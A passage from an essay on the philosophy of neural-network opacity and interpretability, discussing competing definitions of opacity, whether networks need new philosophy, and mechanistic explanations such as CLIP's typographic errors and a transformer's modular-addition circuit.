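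Size makes both models inference-opaque, since nobody can keep track of a million nested questions. If a classifier rates a short film review as positive, we can say that eight favourable words outweighed four unfavourable ones, but that kind of explanation no longer helps with thousands of words. Size does not make the models training-opaque, though. Each probability in a huge Naive Bayes classifier is still a simple statistic that someone can calculate from the data.

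Continuity, nonlinearity and instrumentality do not by themselves produce either kind of opacity. A small Naive Bayes classifier is continuous and a small decision tree is nonlinear, yet people understand both. Søgaard also chains two nonlinear rules. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the result is above 15, the second multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. Numbers up to 15 therefore stay the same, those above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and larger ones become 12x + 19. This takes a moment to work out but is not hard to understand. Instrumentality is similar. A hidden unit combines several inputs into one quantity, just as the concept of mass combines volume and density, and a small tree that splits on mass is still easy to read.

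Incrementality produces training-opacity. Even in a network with only two parameters, thousands of examples may have nudged each one, in an order that nobody recorded and that may have affected the result. Some step-by-step algorithms are exceptions because they guarantee the same result in any order. But incrementality does not produce inference-opacity. A network's random starting weights could, by an extraordinary coincidence, exactly match the weights of a trained network. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to read, although only one had been trained.

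Small random forests trained step by step are both instrumental and incremental, yet transparent. Søgaard uses them to answer the objection that the five properties cause opacity only in combination, and reports finding no small model of any kind that is inference-opaque. The small networks that Rumelhart and colleagues trained support this answer, since they were readable despite having every property on the list except size.

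Whether the pattern always holds depends on what "saying why" requires. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) mentions a rule from population biology that replaces x with 4x(1 − x). Applying it ten times turns 0.51 into about 0.530 but 0.52 into about 0.996. Anyone with a calculator can follow the ten steps, so Søgaard could call the rule transparent. By Beisbart's standard it is fairly opaque, because hardly anyone could have anticipated the effect of changing the starting value by 0.01.

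Stein and Raidl also question how much a record of training would help. Søgaard thinks such a record would make the origin of the weights accessible, though it would be far too long to take in. Stein and Raidl point out that developers already have the code, the data and the settings, and still struggle to predict how training will go. In one experiment they cite, a network learned from one set of random starting weights but not from another, although the distributions the weights were drawn from differed in only one parameter. Developers with a complete record would be in much the same position as Susan.

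### Interpretability, explanation and trust

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and found that they used the word in several senses. Some meant transparency, which concerns how a model works. Others meant post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about an output without necessarily revealing how the model produced it.

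Lipton divides transparency into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Zerilli's term "fathomable" comes from this idea. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Training can be proven to reach a unique solution for linear models, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

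Linear models are not always transparent in the other two ways. One with thousands of inputs is too large for a person to simulate, and the weights of a linear model can be misleading. The weight that connects vaccination with flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age as an input. Lipton concludes that a compact network can be more transparent than a very large linear model or a deep decision tree.

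LIME, a method that Creel discusses, explains a system's output after the fact by fitting a simple linear model to the system's behaviour around a single case. It might show a doctor that a diagnosis of flu rested on sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. This list comes from the linear model rather than the original system, so people can have an explanation of the output while the system itself remains opaque. The same is true of human decisions. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and who now unknowingly relies partly on eyebrows to diagnose the condition. The doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but those reasons may not include the eyebrows.

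If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, good test results can justify it without any interpretability. Lipton describes another meaning, confidence that the model will serve people's real aims, and gives an example of how an accurate model can fail to do so. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. They did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put them in danger. A doctor who could understand how the model made its predictions would have had good reason to trust it less.

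Beisbart and Räz (2022) found in their review, *Philosophy of science at sea*, that definitions of interpretability still conflicted. Some concern understanding how a model operates, and others extracting knowledge about relationships in the data. These match two of the questions from the first section: how a trained network works and what it shows about the world.

The review also discusses a proposal by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher to separate interpretability from explainability. They argue that deep networks already have explanations, such as a causal account that runs through all the units, but that such an account is too complicated to understand. Interpretation, on their view, makes it easier to understand by relating it to a second explanation. Beisbart and Räz object that researchers who try to interpret a network do not usually have a first explanation to start from. They prefer to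 treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding.

Their usage is closer to what researchers are trying to achieve, since researchers aren't satisfied with a causal account that nobody can follow. It defines interpretability as the degree to which people can come to know why a network produces its outputs, which is roughly the opposite of opacity in Beisbart's sense. The audience still matters, because an engineer and a rejected loan applicant ask different questions. But Beisbart and Räz insist that whether someone has properly answered a given question is objective.

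### Four cases

The definitions are easiest to compare by applying them to four systems. The first is the staircase network. The second is a published decision tree with about a million endpoints. If the tree is balanced, each decision takes about 20 yes-or-no questions, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The third is a lender's secret formula, which starts at 100, subtracts 20 for each late payment and 1 for each percentage point of the applicant's debt ratio, and approves anyone who scores 50 or more. The fourth is a large language model whose developer has published the weights.

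| System | Epistemically opaque to | Available transparency | Grade of access | Inference- or training-opaque | Difficulty of understanding an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or network | nobody who has studied it | all three kinds | fathomable, if nonlinear systems can be | neither | very low |
| Very large decision tree | everybody, if every branch is relevant | structural and run | intelligible | inference-opaque | low for one decision |
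| Secret credit formula | applicants | all three kinds, for the lender's staff | fathomable | neither | very low for the staff |
| Language model with published weights | everybody | run and partly structural | tractable | both | very high |

The credit formula is opaque only on Humphreys's definition, which can be applied from the applicant's point of view. Creel sets secrecy aside, Søgaard considers experts who can inspect the system, and Beisbart considers scientists who have set it up. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls the applicant's situation "shallow opacity", which affects users and the people whose data a system processes, and uses "standard opacity" for the kind that also affects experts. An applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 30 per cent scores 30 and gets no loan. Anyone who has the formula can see that the applicant would have got the loan with one fewer late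 payment. The applicant needs the lender to disclose the formula, and research on neural networks would not help.

The decision tree is opaque by Søgaard's definition but not by Beisbart's. Søgaard asks whether experts can say why the tree gives its outputs in general, and a million endings are too many for that. Beisbart judges a method by its typical uses, and a typical use of this tree follows one path of 20 questions. A rejected applicant could read that path and see where a different answer would have led. A regulator who wanted to know whether the tree ever treats two similar groups differently would have to consider all the paths, so Søgaard's definition is better for that purpose.

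The language model is opaque on every definition, but publishing its weights still helps, because outsiders can then record every number in a run and experiment on the model's parts. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) separates structural opacity, which concerns a model's computations, from semantic opacity, which remains when nobody can express those computations in concepts that experts use. Published weights reduce structural opacity but may not reduce semantic opacity. Humphreys raised a similar worry in his later work with Ramón Alvarado, which asked whether some representations that match no familiar concept might be permanently unknowable, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts. The model also remains training-opaque, because its weights don't record the order in which it saw its training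 examples.

Whether the model is essentially opaque depends on which of its elements are relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, no human will ever know them all. If a much shorter description contains everything that matters, people might one day learn it, and the model would then stop being opaque.

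## Whether neural networks need a philosophy of their own

Humphreys defined epistemic opacity in order to argue that computer simulation had given philosophers of science new problems. Some philosophers now argue the same about neural networks, but they could mean any of these claims:

- Networks are a new technology.
- Networks put old philosophical problems in a new setting.
- Networks raise problems that existing philosophy cannot even state.

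Neural networks are a new technology, but most technologies do not need a philosophy. An old problem may look different in a new setting, which is a good reason to study it there, but that work still belongs to the existing debate. Only the last claim, which I will call the strong claim, would justify a separate philosophy with its own concepts. Showing that a problem is unsolved does not establish the strong claim, since philosophers have stated the problem of induction clearly for centuries without agreeing on a solution.

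### The dispute over computer simulation

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, held that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". Other philosophers had written that simulations create parallel worlds for experiments, need a new theory of knowledge, change how models relate to things, and lie somewhere between theory and experiment. Frigg and Reiss found each supposed novelty elsewhere in science. For example, researchers who test whether smoking causes cancer in mice, or put a model wing in a wind tunnel, also study one system to learn about another.

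Their best example is a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. If the hinge is locked, anyone with enough mathematics can solve the equation of motion on paper. If the hinge is free, only a numerical approximation is possible. But the symbol for the angle at the hinge still stands for that angle, so the equation represents the pendulum in the same way as before.

Humphreys replied that simulation pushes people away from the centre of knowledge. From Locke to Kuhn, philosophers had mostly studied what human beings can know and how they come to know it. Now machines do part of the work that no person can do or check. People therefore have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he called the anthropocentric predicament. Earlier scientists also depended on theories and models, but these suited human minds, whereas a simulation has to suit the computer as well.

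He named four issues that follow from this predicament. Simulations are opaque, computers change how scientists apply a model to the world, the calculation takes place in real time, and philosophers have to consider what people can do in practice as well as in principle.

Frigg and Reiss do concede one new difficulty. When a simulation makes a false prediction, the fault may lie in the model's assumptions or in the method of calculation, and scientists often cannot test the two separately. If the model can be solved on paper, they know that one of its assumptions is wrong. This is a version of a problem that Pierre Duhem raised long before computers, but it had not previously arisen inside a single model.

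Humphreys's claim that simulation requires a new epistemology is weaker than it sounds, because he also says that nothing in philosophy is ever entirely new, and he states the predicament in familiar terms such as understanding and ability. His argument shows that philosophers had neglected a problem, not that they had no way to state it.

### Which of the four issues apply to networks

Opacity clearly applies to neural networks. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who noted that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. A list of a billion weights is similar, but physicists already know what temperature is, while researchers studying a network may have no existing concept to look for.

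How scientists apply a model is a more serious issue for networks than for simulations. The pendulum example works because someone decided what each symbol meant before the computer started. Suppose engineers instead train a network to predict the pendulum's next position from its previous ones. The inputs and outputs have meanings, but nobody has decided that any weight stands for friction or the length of the arm. Frigg and Reiss's reply therefore does not apply to such a network.

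Time matters less for neural networks. Humphreys observes that a weather model is useless for prediction if it takes too long to run. Trained networks are usually fast, and scientists often use them to replace slow simulations. Many networks, such as those that label photographs, also do not represent anything that unfolds in time. The order of events matters mainly during training, when it can affect the final weights.

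The distinction between practice and principle also applies to neural networks, but it does not capture the whole difficulty. Someone who could check every step of a simulation would learn whether it had solved its equations. Someone who checked every step of a network would learn only whether the arithmetic was right, not why the network produces good answers.

The main new feature of neural networks is that no person wrote the procedure they follow. People choose the design, the data and the training rule, and training produces the procedure. Computers also find numbers automatically in ordinary statistics. If a statistician fits the formula weight = a × height + b to a set of measurements, the computer finds a and b. But the statistician chose the formula and knows that a is the extra weight that goes with each extra centimetre. With a deep network, people don't know what most of the fitted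 numbers mean or what procedure they form together.

### Not knowing what a network has learned

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge restates an argument from 2022 that neural networks are opaque in two ways. People may not know how a network learns and computes, much as they may not know how a complicated simulation runs. They may also not know what the network has learned, meaning which features of the data its success depends on. Boge holds that simulations are not opaque in this second way, because people program the relevant information into them.

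An experiment in particle physics by Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek shows the difference. They trained a network to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones. Physicists would do this partly by calculating the particle's mass. To see whether the network used the mass too, they reweighted the data so that mass no longer helped to distinguish the two kinds of collision. Suppose 90 of 100 new-particle collisions have a high mass and 10 a low one, and the reverse is true of 100 ordinary collisions. If each of the 90 counts as 1/90 and each of the 10 as 1/10, both kinds have a total of 1 at high mass and 1 at low mass.

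In one version of the experiment, removing the mass in this way made the network fail. In another, the network still did better than guessing until the researchers also removed information related to the angles at which particles emerged. The researchers learned what the network used, but not how its weights calculated it. Other researchers have used artificial patterns, whose meaning was irrelevant, to study how layers change during training. Boge concludes that the two kinds of opacity are independent, since researchers can reduce either one without reducing the other.

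Chang and colleagues knew to test for mass because physicists already had the concept. Boge worries about cases where nobody has the right concept. A network trained without labels might detect unexpected events at energies physicists have never explored, and explaining those events might take ideas as unfamiliar as those of quantum theory once were. Boge argues that this could open an unprecedented gap between discovery and explanation. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2023), Boge named this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. An "actually smart" Hans would be a network whose success depends on real features of the world that nobody has recognised.

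Discovery has run ahead of explanation before. In 1888 Johannes Rydberg published a formula for the wavelengths λ of light in certain spectra, which for hydrogen is

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

where R is a constant and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ the larger. Niels Bohr's model of the atom explained it 25 years later. But physicists could read the formula, so they knew what pattern they had to explain. With a network, the pattern itself may be hidden. This makes the possible gap wider than Rydberg's, though it is still a gap of a familiar kind.

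People can also be unaware of what they have learned. The doctor in the previous section, for example, unknowingly relied on bushy eyebrows to diagnose sleep apnoea. People were therefore already opaque in this way, though such opacity may be new among scientific tools.

Boge also concedes that AI does not create a deeper opacity than was already possible. Boge and Paul Grünke distinguished processes that a person does not fully know, those that the person cannot fully know, and those that nobody can fully know, and concluded that all three occur without AI. Even the manufacturers of measuring instruments only partly know how their products behave, and combining several instruments adds uncertainty.

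### Grounds for relying on a network

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks and asks what justifies them. A good track record, the obvious justification, may not be enough, because engineers can train several networks that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use. In some fields, events that the test data missed are also common enough to matter.

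Scientists can rely on some instruments because of physical laws. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas, that electron frees others, and the resulting charge is large enough to measure. People can use such instruments without knowing the laws behind them. Seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without understanding refraction, and alchemists used litmus without knowing about pH. A neural network runs on a physical computer, but Duede argues that its reliability depends on the function it has learned, not on a law that connects its output to the world.

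Other instruments are reliable because they carry out a procedure whose principles we understand. Duede counts simulations among these instruments and agrees with Frigg and Reiss that if the equations, the approximation method and the computer are all well supported, it matters little that nobody can check every step. With a neural network, however, we know the arithmetic but not the principles that make it work.

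We also don't rely on networks the way we rely on experts. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is true, but this is reasonable only if someone has a proof that others can examine. Duede argues that even if a network has something like reasons, nobody can examine them. He concludes that reliance on networks is a distinct kind of reliance, and expects experiments on the networks themselves to justify it.

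Neural networks may differ from physical instruments only in degree. People can calibrate a thermometer without any theory by testing it across its range. Testing a network that classifies photographs this way is much harder, because photographs can be unfamiliar in so many ways. But tests do reveal some limits. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes a network that replaced part of a climate model and failed when sea-surface temperatures rose by more than 4 degrees, beyond the range of its training data.

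Buijsman and Durán also describe computational reliabilism, an account that Durán developed with Nico Formanek. It holds that people are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and it counts tests, past successes and expert knowledge as evidence of reliability. The account applies an older theory of justification and can be extended to networks. It leaves part of Duede's question open because it does not explain how to weigh these kinds of evidence. But it shows that philosophers can state the question using existing theories.

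Duede's argument also works best for networks that only output a prediction. When a language model writes a proof, mathematicians can check it line by line and accept the theorem on the same grounds as if a person had written the proof.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a related problem about trust. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and a widely held view is that this requires trusting people who can be held accountable. If a network is essentially opaque, no accountable person understands everything it has learned. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to argue in response that scientists can rely on an opaque system without this kind of trust.

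*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also discusses AlphaFold. It presents three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, predictions are scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles, and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper defends the first two, so it rejects the third, drawing on Alexander Bird's existing account of scientific knowledge, which does not tie it to individual minds.

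Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* comes closer to supporting the strong claim. Philosophers developed most of their vocabulary for discussing how we rely on others with humans in mind, and Bell warns that it may not fit AI systems. That vocabulary may need adjusting, but Bell can still use it to ask which AI "pseudoexperts" we should rely on, just as we ask which human experts to trust.

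### Whether deep networks differ in kind from shallow ones

Cameron Buckner complained in *Deep Learning* that mainstream philosophy journals had published almost nothing on the subject by 2018. Philosophers who did mention networks tended to repeat debates from the 1980s and 1990s, when networks were much shallower. The image-recognising networks Buckner describes have more layers and several kinds of unit, and most of their units connect only to a small region of the previous layer. Their training also includes measures to keep them from memorising the examples, such as switching off some units from time to time.

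Deep networks may not differ in kind from shallow ones. Adding a hidden layer let networks compute functions they could not compute before, such as exclusive or. Buckner accepts that further layers do not so obviously allow a new kind of function, but they can make learning and computation exponentially more efficient.

Folding a strip of paper illustrates this. Two rectified linear units can compute |x|, since max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|. This folds the number line at zero and gives a graph with two straight pieces. If the next layer computes ||x| − 2|, the graph has four pieces, with bends at −2, 0 and 2. A third layer that computes |||x| − 2| − 1| gives eight. With suitable constants, ten such layers produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces from 20 units. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can add at most one bend, so the same graph would take at least 1,023 units.

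Buckner argues that this should not be dismissed as mere efficiency, because efficiency would be decisive in competition between creatures with limited time and resources. Humphreys's point about practice supports this. If philosophers should consider what is feasible as well as what is possible in principle, a saving of this size can matter a great deal.

Buckner is right that arguments about shallow networks may fail for deep ones, and philosophers have since written about deep learning at length. But the differences between shallow and deep networks do not support the strong claim. Many of the ten questions that Buckner recommends to philosophers are old questions in a new setting, such as whether general knowledge can come from experience and who is liable when a machine injures someone. Some of the differences are also specific to convolutional networks. For example, their connections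 are mostly local, whereas in the transformers behind language models, distant words can influence each other directly.

### Networks on the same scale as other models

Julie Jebeile, Vincent Lam and Tim Räz argue that machine-learning models lie on a continuous scale with other climate models. As Buijsman and Durán report, the three find that machine-learning models often predict more accurately but are harder to understand, represent the climate less accurately and fit less clearly with background knowledge. It is also harder to tell under what conditions these models hold.

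Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger compare a one-equation model of the earth's energy balance with a model learned from data. Both reproduce the past century's temperature rise only if their inputs include human influences. Knüsel and Baumberger conclude that the learned model can also help explain the warming, though less well. Buijsman and Durán object that the learned model shows that human influences matter but not why they cause warming. They also doubt whether scientists could justify using it this way without the equation to compare it with.

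Suzanne Kawamleh is more critical. In her view, the network fails beyond 4 degrees because it does not represent the physical processes that form clouds and move heat. If she is right, networks can rank very low on the scale. But she judges them by how reliable they are and what they represent, as scientists judge any model. Her criticism therefore supports the view that networks and other models belong on one scale, even if they are far apart on it.

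### A calculator, a simulation, an expert and a network

The table applies the proposed marks of novelty to four things that people rely on.

| Proposed mark of novelty | Pocket calculator | Climate simulation | Human expert | Trained deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check every step in practice | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No person wrote the procedure | no | no, though some numbers are tuned | yes | yes |
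| Most inner parts have no assigned meaning | no | no | yes, for brain cells | yes |
| People may not know what it has learned from examples | no | hardly | yes | yes |
| Its ability depends on many learned layers | no | no | probably, at least in vision | yes |
| Nobody can assess the principles or reasons behind a result | no | no | no, if the expert gives good reasons | yes, unless the output contains them |

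The calculator has none of the marks, and the simulation clearly has only the first, which helps to explain why Frigg and Reiss were unimpressed. The human expert has nearly all of them. The philosophy blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes that human minds are often opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to each other and sometimes to themselves. Most of what separates networks from earlier scientific tools therefore makes them more like people, and philosophers have long discussed how we can know other minds and when to believe what others tell us.

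That literature needs some changes before it applies to networks. We can hold an expert responsible, and other people have bodies and upbringings much like ours, which gives us some reason to expect that they use similar concepts. Neither is true of a network. Like people, networks learn without anyone writing down what they learn, but some of our usual reasons for relying on people do not apply to them. None of the other three has this combination, so networks deserve close study. But we can describe each part of the combination in existing terms, so it does not establish the strong claim.

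The last row is the best evidence that networks are special, but it may not stay that way, because it depends on how much people currently know about trained networks. If researchers could state the procedure a network has learned and explain why it works, our reasons for relying on that network would be much like our reasons for relying on a climate simulation.

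## What counts as an explanation of a trained network

One way to explain a network's outputs is to state the procedure it has learned, but there are others. Mistakes made by CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet, show how these explanations differ. CLIP can classify a picture of an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, a kind of mistake that Gabriel Goh and others reported in 2021. Kästner and Crook use it in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) to argue that most methods of explaining AI leave out how a system works as a whole.

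### Four explanations of one mistake

Someone who asks why CLIP answered "phone" could get any of these answers:

| Kind of explanation | Answer | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Training history | CLIP learned from internet pictures, and words in a picture often recur in the text beside it | whether training on other pictures would have prevented the mistake |
| Function | reading words in a picture helps to match it with the right text | which other tasks would reward the same behaviour |
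| Input features | the label raised the score for "phone" | what CLIP would have answered without the label |
| Mechanism | some units respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name | which other labels will fool CLIP, and what happens if engineers alter those units |

The answers about training and function are plausible guesses, while the other two are based on experiments. All four can be true at once, but knowing one does not reveal the others. Kästner and Crook point out that a method that highlights the label does not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the apple. The discovery of the shared units helped explain this.

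A second network could make the same mistake through a different mechanism. It might have one group of units for recognising objects and another for reading, with the reading units determining the output when the two groups conflict. The explanation by input features is the same for both networks, because the label caused the mistake in each. But engineers could repair the second network by weakening its reading units, without affecting how well it recognises objects. Weakening CLIP's shared units would probably damage both reading and object recognition.

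The best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. *How can we trust opaque systems* (2025) draws this conclusion from a short review of theories of explanation in the philosophy of science.

### Mechanisms in biology

Philosophers developed the idea of mechanistic explanation largely by studying biology. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, and its mechanism consists of chambers that contract in turn and valves that keep the blood from flowing back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists three widely cited definitions. In one, from 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what those parts do and how they are organised.

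How the parts are organised matters as much as the parts themselves. In the staircase network, h₂ connects to the output with a weight of −1. If that weight were +1, the same three units would compute plain "or".

A mechanism is also different from an explanation. According to Povich's *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, philosophers roughly agree that a mechanism produces, underlies or maintains something, and that a mechanistic explanation describes the mechanism. For example, the heart is a mechanism, and a textbook chapter about it contains the explanation.

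Biologists find mechanisms partly by dividing what a system does into simpler tasks (decomposition) and working out which part does each task (localisation). They can then check the result by putting the parts back together to see whether they produce the original behaviour (recomposition).

### Why explaining a network piece by piece may not be enough

Kästner and Crook say that most research on explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each one to a situation. LIME, for example, estimates how much each input mattered to one decision. Another family of methods finds a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, but argue that they are not enough:

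1. People who use AI where mistakes are dangerous need to anticipate how it will behave in new situations and be able to intervene.
2. Testing cannot cover every situation, because there are too many possible inputs.
3. Knowing how a system's parts work together helps people to anticipate its behaviour and control it.
4. Separate explanations of individual decisions do not add up to that knowledge.

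They conclude that researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms, combining several methods in one investigation and revising their hypotheses as they go. This is what they mean by mechanistic interpretability. They note that the European Union's AI Act similarly requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to properly understand the systems' capacities and limitations.

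Their main example is the study of InceptionV1, an image-recognising network, by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others. Olah and his colleagues first generated pictures that strongly activated each unit in the early layers, and grouped the units by what they seemed to detect, such as lines or curves. They then traced the connections into the curve detectors back to the input. The curve detectors might have been responding to particular curved objects, so the researchers also tested them with artificial curves. The detectors responded to these regardless of colour or filling. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters over five layers. It combines simple edge detectors into detectors for lines and slight curves, then combines those into curve detectors.

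Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded to pictures much as the trained circuit did. This passes Lillicrap and Kording's test of writing a network without training it, but only for one small part of a network.

The example supports Kästner and Crook's case for coordinated research better than it supports their demand to explain the whole network. InceptionV1's early layers are only part of the network, though a much larger part than a single decision. Kästner and Crook's argument is best read as a claim about which parts to explain. A curve detector works the same way for every picture, so what researchers learn about it applies beyond the pictures they tested.

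Critics may say that biology is a poor model because neuroscientists still do not understand the brain after decades of work. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers know every weight in a network, can change any part of it precisely and repeat every experiment. They admit that a network's functions may not correspond to single units or layers, and say that researchers can find out how far a given network can be taken apart only by trying. They concede that this research is expensive and may not be worthwhile where little is at stake.

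### Four requirements

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field more narrowly. On their account, an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it meets four requirements:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, and not the software around it. A language model only gives probabilities for the next piece of text. Other software picks one and may also let the model use tools.
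- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions that merely help people to predict it.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the steps from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

Of the four explanations of CLIP's mistake, only the mechanism is of the right kind, and it would need much more detail to leave no gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the other kinds have some value. They acknowledge that the first requirement reflects how the field happened to develop and limits what it can explain. For example, when several models work together, explaining each model may not explain what the group does.

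### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. The network is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network first turns each number n into an angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two angles, using sums that approximate these identities:

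cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c is the correct remainder.

With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/113 ≈ 3.19 degrees. The number 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3, for a total of 477.9. That is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, which is the angle for 37. The network doesn't have to subtract 113 separately, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the starting point.

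A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network instead adds the scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the underlying idea without trigonometry. The network represents numbers as rotations and carries out one rotation after the other.

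Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores raised the error considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. They also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the error by only 3 per cent and did not change accuracy.

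The explanation meets all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirements but is not quite complete. The other 79 hidden units fit the formulas less well, and the sum of cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. The explanation also does not cover every network that can do this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms.

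Knowing the mechanism also helped Nanda and colleagues explain the network's training. They had trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the five frequencies during training and found that the network memorised the pairs during the first 1,400 passes and gradually built the circular method over the next 8,000. The jump came only after that, as the network lost what it had memorised. Training included a penalty on large weights, and the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does.

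This kind of history is still unusual. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has mostly described which mechanisms networks learn and less often explained how and why those mechanisms form.

Grokking also shows that it can be hard to tell whether an explanation is ontic. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains the switch from memorising to generalising by comparing how efficiently the two kinds of circuit use their weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this explanation as non-ontic because efficiency is a hypothesised measure. But the circuits are real, and their efficiency could be a real property too, just as fuel consumption is a real property of a car.

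### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the circular method as evidence for a more ambitious claim, which they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. It holds that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, and that researchers can extract them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world has regularities, so data about it can be compressed. A formula and a starting position, for instance, can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions.
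2. A network that does well on new examples has captured some of these regularities.
3. It captures them in internal structures that form during training.
4. Those structures produce its outputs, so describing them explains the outputs.

They call the ideal explanation in terms of these structures the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer. For example, "or, but not both" gives the right outputs for the exclusive-or network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained, but it is not a faithful explanation because it does not match that network's steps.

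The hypothesis holds only if a network has learned general structure instead of memorising cases. Early in training, the addition network had a mechanism for the pairs it had memorised, but there may have been no way to describe that mechanism much more briefly than by listing the pairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise and others rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

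People must also be able to understand the structures, and the argument does not show that they can. A compressed computer file, for example, is shorter than the original but usually harder to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this gap and fill it with a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of intelligent systems within some class. This would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, and they leave defining the class of systems to later work.

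A follow-up to the addition study shows how a familiar concept can be mistaken for an alien one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that when networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime number are analyzed with a mathematical tool suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter. Earlier researchers had used a tool suited to addition, so they found all the frequencies in use and no readable method.

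The method works because the powers of a suitable number produce every remainder except zero. Modulo 7, for example, 3² gives 2, 3³ gives 6 and 3⁵ gives 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and 3⁵ gives the answer, 5. The network turns multiplication into addition this way, then adds on a circle. A network may therefore be unreadable only because its readers lack the right concept. But mathematicians already had this concept, so the case is weak evidence about networks that use concepts nobody has.

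Another objection is that if a mechanism differs from a description of it, as Povich's summary implies, then a network no more contains an explanation of its outputs than a heart contains an explanation of pumping. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that a network, unlike a heart, computes with representations of things outside it, but that difference doesn't make the computation an explanation. The hypothesis is more plausible as the claim that networks that do well on new examples contain mechanisms that people can describe briefly, and researchers need only that claim.

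### How a language model adds 36 and 59

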